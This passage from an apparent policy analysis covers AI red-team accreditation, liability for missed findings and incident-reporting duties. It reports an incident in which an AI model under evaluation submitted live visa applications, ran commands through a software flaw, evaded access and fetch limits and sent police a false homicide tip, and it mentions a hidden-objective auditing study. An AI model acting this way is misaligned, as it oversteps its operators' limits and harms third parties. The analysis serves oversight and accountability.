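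The roadmap's first step towards better assurance focused on individual workers. The department planned to convene professional bodies and others to write a code of ethics and describe the skills assurance workers need, which could lead to professional certification. It also planned guidance on what companies should tell assessors, and an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. It left the accreditation of firms for later because the standards were not yet mature. The government that published the roadmap has since left office, and its successor may not have kept all of these plans.

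Certifying individuals first makes sense while the standards are unfinished, but it doesn't stop their employers from accepting a poor scope or a veto. Accrediting firms could cover those conditions. For example, UKAS could refuse to accredit a firm that let clients edit its findings without disclosing the changes. Testers need different rules from auditors. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for laboratories, calls for validated methods. A laboratory could meet that requirement when repeating known attacks or measuring a grader's errors, but hardly when inventing a new jailbreak.

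An accreditor could test red-teaming firms by giving them a model whose hidden faults it already knows. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar exercise, in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. One exercise with four teams is not enough to set a pass mark, but an accreditor that repeated it every year with new faults would learn which firms find them and how much access they need. An insurer or regulator could use the results.

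## Who answers when a finding is missed or ignored

If the pharmacy's chatbot shows a man his neighbour's prescription a month after launch, any of several parties might have been able to prevent it: the developer that trained the model, the pharmacy that deployed it, the red team, an auditor who reviewed the test, or a government body that examined the model. Each party's responsibility depends on what it knew and what it had the power to do.

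### What each party could have done

| | Nobody found the flaw | Someone found it, but nobody fixed it | Someone found it and kept it quiet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Test more widely, with knowledge of the training that nobody else has | Retrain, add a safeguard or delay the release | Warn customers and other developers |
| Deployer | Attack the whole product, including the database | Fix its own software or switch off the feature | Tell its customers and the developer |
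| Tester | Try the attacks the plan called for, and state which ones it left out | Take the finding to someone more senior | Press for disclosure, if the contract allows it |
| Auditor | Notice which attackers nobody imitated | List the open finding in the opinion | Refuse to give a clean opinion |
| Government body | Look for more than one kind of flaw | Warn the company, or use whatever powers it has | Publish, unless secrecy rules or an agreement prevent it |

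The pharmacy decided that 300 tries were enough, so testers who made all 300 as agreed are not to blame for missing a leak that took 3,000. They would be at fault if they had skipped part of the plan or told the directors that 300 tries without a leak proved the chatbot safe. Once they report a leak, responsibility passes to the people who can fix it or stop the launch. Keeping a finding quiet mostly harms people outside the company. In the training-data case described earlier, for example, OpenAI fixed a flaw that Google's later models still had.

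In practice the parties may blame one another. Before the government forced Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, Anthropic had tested the model with officials and received their approval to deploy it, according to a person close to the company cited by the Miami Herald. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problems. If the first account is right, government testers missed the narrow jailbreak, as Anthropic's own testers did, but only Anthropic and its customers suffered the consequences. The customers would struggle to sue the government testers because US law largely shields federal agencies from claims over their policy judgements.

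No official scheme yet divides responsibility for missed or ignored findings. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report on a May 2026 workshop about AI incidents, lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. Until those responsibilities are clarified, they will depend mainly on contracts and general law.

### Negligence and product liability

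To win a negligence claim, the neighbour must show that the pharmacy owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her harm. Red-team records matter mostly for deciding whether the pharmacy took reasonable care. If nobody found the leak, the court asks whether a careful pharmacy would have tested for it. If the testers found it, the pharmacy can no longer argue that the leak was unforeseeable, and the dispute is about whether leaving it unfixed was reasonable.

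American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*. Suppose the database fix costs £20,000 and the pharmacy faces a 10 per cent chance of a leak that would do £1 million of damage. The expected loss is £100,000, so failing to make the fix looks careless. A red team's measured success rate helps to establish *P*, so either side could cite it if it supports their case.

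A deployer can't shift responsibility to its software. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the company compressed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into a week, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. OpenAI has denied responsibility. Even if the parents prove that testing was cut short, they also have to connect this to their son's death, for example by showing that more testing would have revealed the danger and that OpenAI would have acted on it.

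Product liability focuses on defects in the product, and in some cases a claimant does not have to prove carelessness. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product-liability claims against Character.AI over her son's death, but only where they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas its chatbot expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case will not produce a verdict.

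The European Union has settled the question by legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The maker of a component can also be liable, which could include the developer of the model inside a chatbot. A company can escape liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence. That would be hard to argue about a fault that an ordinary red team finds quickly. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it would help a customer whom the chatbot harmed with a wrong dose, but the neighbour would have to rely on privacy law.

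### False statements and broken promises

A company that hides a bad test result faces more legal risk if it also tells the public that the product is safe. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against businesses that deceive consumers. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing had found the detector to be only 53 per cent accurate on general-purpose content. A developer that advertises a chatbot as resistant to jailbreaks while its own red team jailbreaks it every day could face the same kind of complaint.

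Investors can sue a company over a false statement if the statement was important, the company knew it was false or was reckless about it, and they lost money as a result. In the closest precedent, which comes from computer security, the Securities and Exchange Commission sued the software company SolarWinds in 2023, alleging that it had published a reassuring description of its security while internal documents described serious weaknesses. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case but allowed the fraud claims about that description to continue. The commission dropped them in November 2025, so no court decided whether they were true. The ruling still shows how an internal test report could become the main evidence in a case about a public statement.

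A developer can separately be held responsible for breaking its published framework. California's SB 53 also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A private claimant can't sue under the law but could cite the broken promise as evidence of carelessness. This gives lawyers a reason to keep promises vague. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that the commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. This is sound advice for a company, but if every company responded by promising less, regulators would have less to enforce.

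### Twenty visa applications

In 2026 an Anthropic model caused an incident that no attacker had prompted. It was meant to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but when the copy failed to load properly or closed, the model submitted the form on the State Department's live website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way. It filed one in May and 19 in August. A State Department official said that staff had processed none of them and that the model had not compromised any of the department's systems, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

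Anthropic discovered these and other incidents in late September. It told the State Department on Thursday 8 October and published an account the next day, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The account describes four kinds of behaviour:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
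- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages

The company did not name the organisations affected, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It had briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. It judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the security incidents it had reported in July and September.

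Another of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about an unsolved murder. The model sent the police a message claiming it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions", Anthropic wrote, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, but the department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

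The model sent the tip on 18 July, so Anthropic took about ten weeks to notice it and then up to two weeks to tell the police. The visa application from May went unnoticed for about four months. Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew, so a duty to report immediately on discovery would have shortened only the smaller part. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. By December it had revised its evaluation process, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

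Responsibility is simpler to assign here than in the pharmacy's case because Anthropic was both the developer and the tester. It wrote the instructions, gave the model access to the live internet and ran the monitoring. The State Department could not have known that a form came from a model in a test. Suing over the applications would still be difficult, because the department seems to have lost little beyond staff time.

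### Which reporting duties are binding

On 9 October the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, responded in a statement to Axios that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that this process "is not optional". Curi and colleagues point out that the statement did not specify penalties or how the government would enforce this. The statement mentions a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers but cites no statute.

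The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until around 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, is to build a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The first meeting did not cover new laws or rules. In mid-November Michael was still working on the reporting procedures with companies, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

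The accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September is also voluntary. On 3 December the task force and the companies set deadlines for four of its goals, including hiring external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The deadlines make it easier to check whether a company keeps its commitments, but the accord still doesn't have the force of law.

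NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices on 16 October, grouped into preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a *control incident* as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside is affected. The limits can be "explicit or implicit", so a developer could not excuse the Philadelphia tip because nobody had prohibited forms. A *near-miss* is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one.

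The agencies do not count an event as a control incident if it happened mainly because an attacker directed the agent, for example through planted text. A customer who talks the pharmacy's chatbot into revealing a prescription has therefore not caused a control incident. Much of what red teams find is of this kind, and it would reach the government through Michael's system, if at all.

Several of the practices would have helped in the visa case. The agencies recommend that developers give an agent clear instructions about the limits of its task and, where possible, let it reach only the sites on an approved list. With such a list, the model would have had to get around a block to open the State Department's website. The agencies also recommend red-teaming these controls before relying on them, but using AI attackers only where a stray action could not harm critical systems.

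| Source of the duty | Is it binding? | What a developer risks by ignoring it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task force statement, October 2026 | The task force insists that it is, but cited no law | Unspecified |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No, though Trump called it "morally binding" | Public criticism, and a possible deception claim if its public promises were false |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices, October 2026 | No | No direct penalty, but a court may use them to judge what reasonable care requires |
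| California's SB 53, with New York and Illinois from January 2027 | Yes, for incidents that meet the legal definition | Civil penalties |
| Article 55 of the EU AI Act | Yes, for serious incidents | Fines or restrictions on the model |

The visa applications probably fall outside California's definition, since they injured nobody and Anthropic hasn't said that its own staff were deceived. Ignoring the task force would still be unwise, because the FTC's chair helps lead it and the Commerce Department showed in June that it was willing to stretch an existing power.

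### When a written finding becomes evidence

A candid report sets out what failed, when the company learned of it and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer observes that this information is as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Companies may therefore test less or write less down.

The incentive to avoid testing is greatest for flaws that are expensive or impossible to repair, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot has a flaw with a 30 per cent chance of harming someone. A court would award £1 million if the pharmacy did not know about the flaw, and £3 million if it knew and did nothing. The pharmacy can expect to pay £300,000 if it doesn't test, and £900,000 if it tests and ignores the result. If the repair costs £200,000, testing and repairing is cheapest. If the repair costs £500,000, a pharmacy that knew about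 the flaw would pay for it, but one that never tested can expect to pay £200,000 less.

Courts can remove much of this incentive by treating a failure to do ordinary testing as seriously as an ignored finding. In the example, not testing would then cost £900,000 too. A legal duty to test has a similar effect, because a company can no longer lawfully avoid findings by not testing. It is hard to know how many companies avoid testing for this reason, since there are no records of tests that never took place.

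#### Sending the test through lawyers

Some companies hire testers through a law firm, hoping legal privilege will keep the results out of court. In the United States, attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and the work-product rule protects documents prepared because of an expected lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts, so the neighbour's lawyer could still ask the pharmacy's engineers how often the chatbot leaked.

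Courts have disagreed about whether a company must hand over its investigation of a data breach. After its 2019 breach, the bank Capital One had its lawyers commission a report from the security firm Mandiant. A federal court ordered the bank to hand it over, largely because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without the prospect of a lawsuit. The retailer Target had run two investigations of its breach, one for ordinary business purposes and one to help its lawyers, and in 2015 a court let it withhold most of the second.

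Careful companies routinely red-team before a launch, so putting a lawyer's name on the contract may protect very little from disclosure. It can also do harm if the testers report only to lawyers, because fewer engineers learn of the flaw and an auditor may not see the log. The pharmacy would do better to follow Target's example by keeping findings, attempts and repairs in its normal register and asking its lawyers for separate advice about the consequences. It also has to keep those records once it expects a lawsuit, because courts can punish a company for destroying evidence.

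#### Protecting people who report

U.S. federal courts generally don't let a claimant use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence or a defect. This rule lets a company fix a flaw promptly after someone is hurt, but it doesn't cover a finding the company recorded before the accident.

Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others in aviation. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, but accidents and crimes are excluded. Because NASA doesn't regulate pilots, they can report to it more freely. According to Hoefer, GovAI has recommended extending AI incident reporting to near-misses and finding ways to encourage early, candid reports.

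Existing legal protection for AI developers is uncertain. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 can shield information that companies share from public disclosure, lawsuits and regulatory use. But Schlangen (2026) explains in *Clarifying Legal Protection for AI Agent Incident Reports* that the protection depends largely on what a report describes and which agency receives it first. A model that submits a visa form has not necessarily created a cyber threat as the Act defines it, and the October practices encourage developers to brief NIST and the NSA without explaining how to keep the protection. Schlangen proposes that the Homeland Security and Justice Departments add worked examples about AI agents to their guidance. Constantin (2026) noted in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that the Act was due to expire in December 2026.

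In November the task force also urged federal agencies to allow at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility for companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. Emergent describes this as relief for AI companies, but a summary of a think tank's newsletter, Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), presents it as help for companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks. Under the second reading, it would protect a hospital that reports an attack by an AI agent, but it might not protect the agent's developer. Either way, it is a recommendation to regulators and doesn't stop private lawsuits.

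Protecting companies can disadvantage the people they harm. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the agencies' guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". One of the ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties, but a victim can't require it. A fair compromise would keep a report confidential if the company sent it promptly, and stop regulators from using it to penalise that company. Courts could still obtain the original logs, victims could still sue, and a company that knew of a serious flaw and didn't fix it would get no protection for that decision.

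### Comparing incidents with tests

An incident report shows what a model did in a situation nobody had planned for, so it can reveal a gap in the test plan. But someone has to check whether the testers had considered the scenario, whether they tried it, and, if they did, why the model passed. In the visa case, a tester could now deliberately break the practice page inside a simulated internet and count how often the model looks for the real form. The 20 applications alone don't give a failure rate, because Anthropic has not said how many times the model reached a broken form and stopped.

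With enough reports, a company can also estimate how much its testing misses. Suppose the pharmacy's red team found 20 kinds of failure, customers later reported 10, and 4 were on both lists. Testing had caught 40 per cent of the failures that customers met. If the two groups found failures independently, and every kind was equally easy to find, the total would be about:

20 × 10 / 4 = 50

The two lists together contain 26 different kinds, so about 24 remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because testers and customers both tend to find the easiest failures first. That increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

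Companies can also learn where to look from another company's incident. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, other developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. In September, OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, along with six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Companies found and chose to publish all of these cases, so a developer that reports more incidents may simply be searching harder than one that reports fewer.

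Nobody outside the companies is yet well placed to make the comparison, because Michael's system will collect incidents while developers, their auditors and CAISSI hold the test results. The task force could connect the two by adding a question to the reporting form about which test should have caught the failure and what that test found. It would also need reports from more than the largest developers. Matias and Zhang write that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026, and they call for independent incident reporting that also covers open models and agents. A business like the pharmacy may be the first to see such a failure, but none of the October measures requires it to tell anyone.
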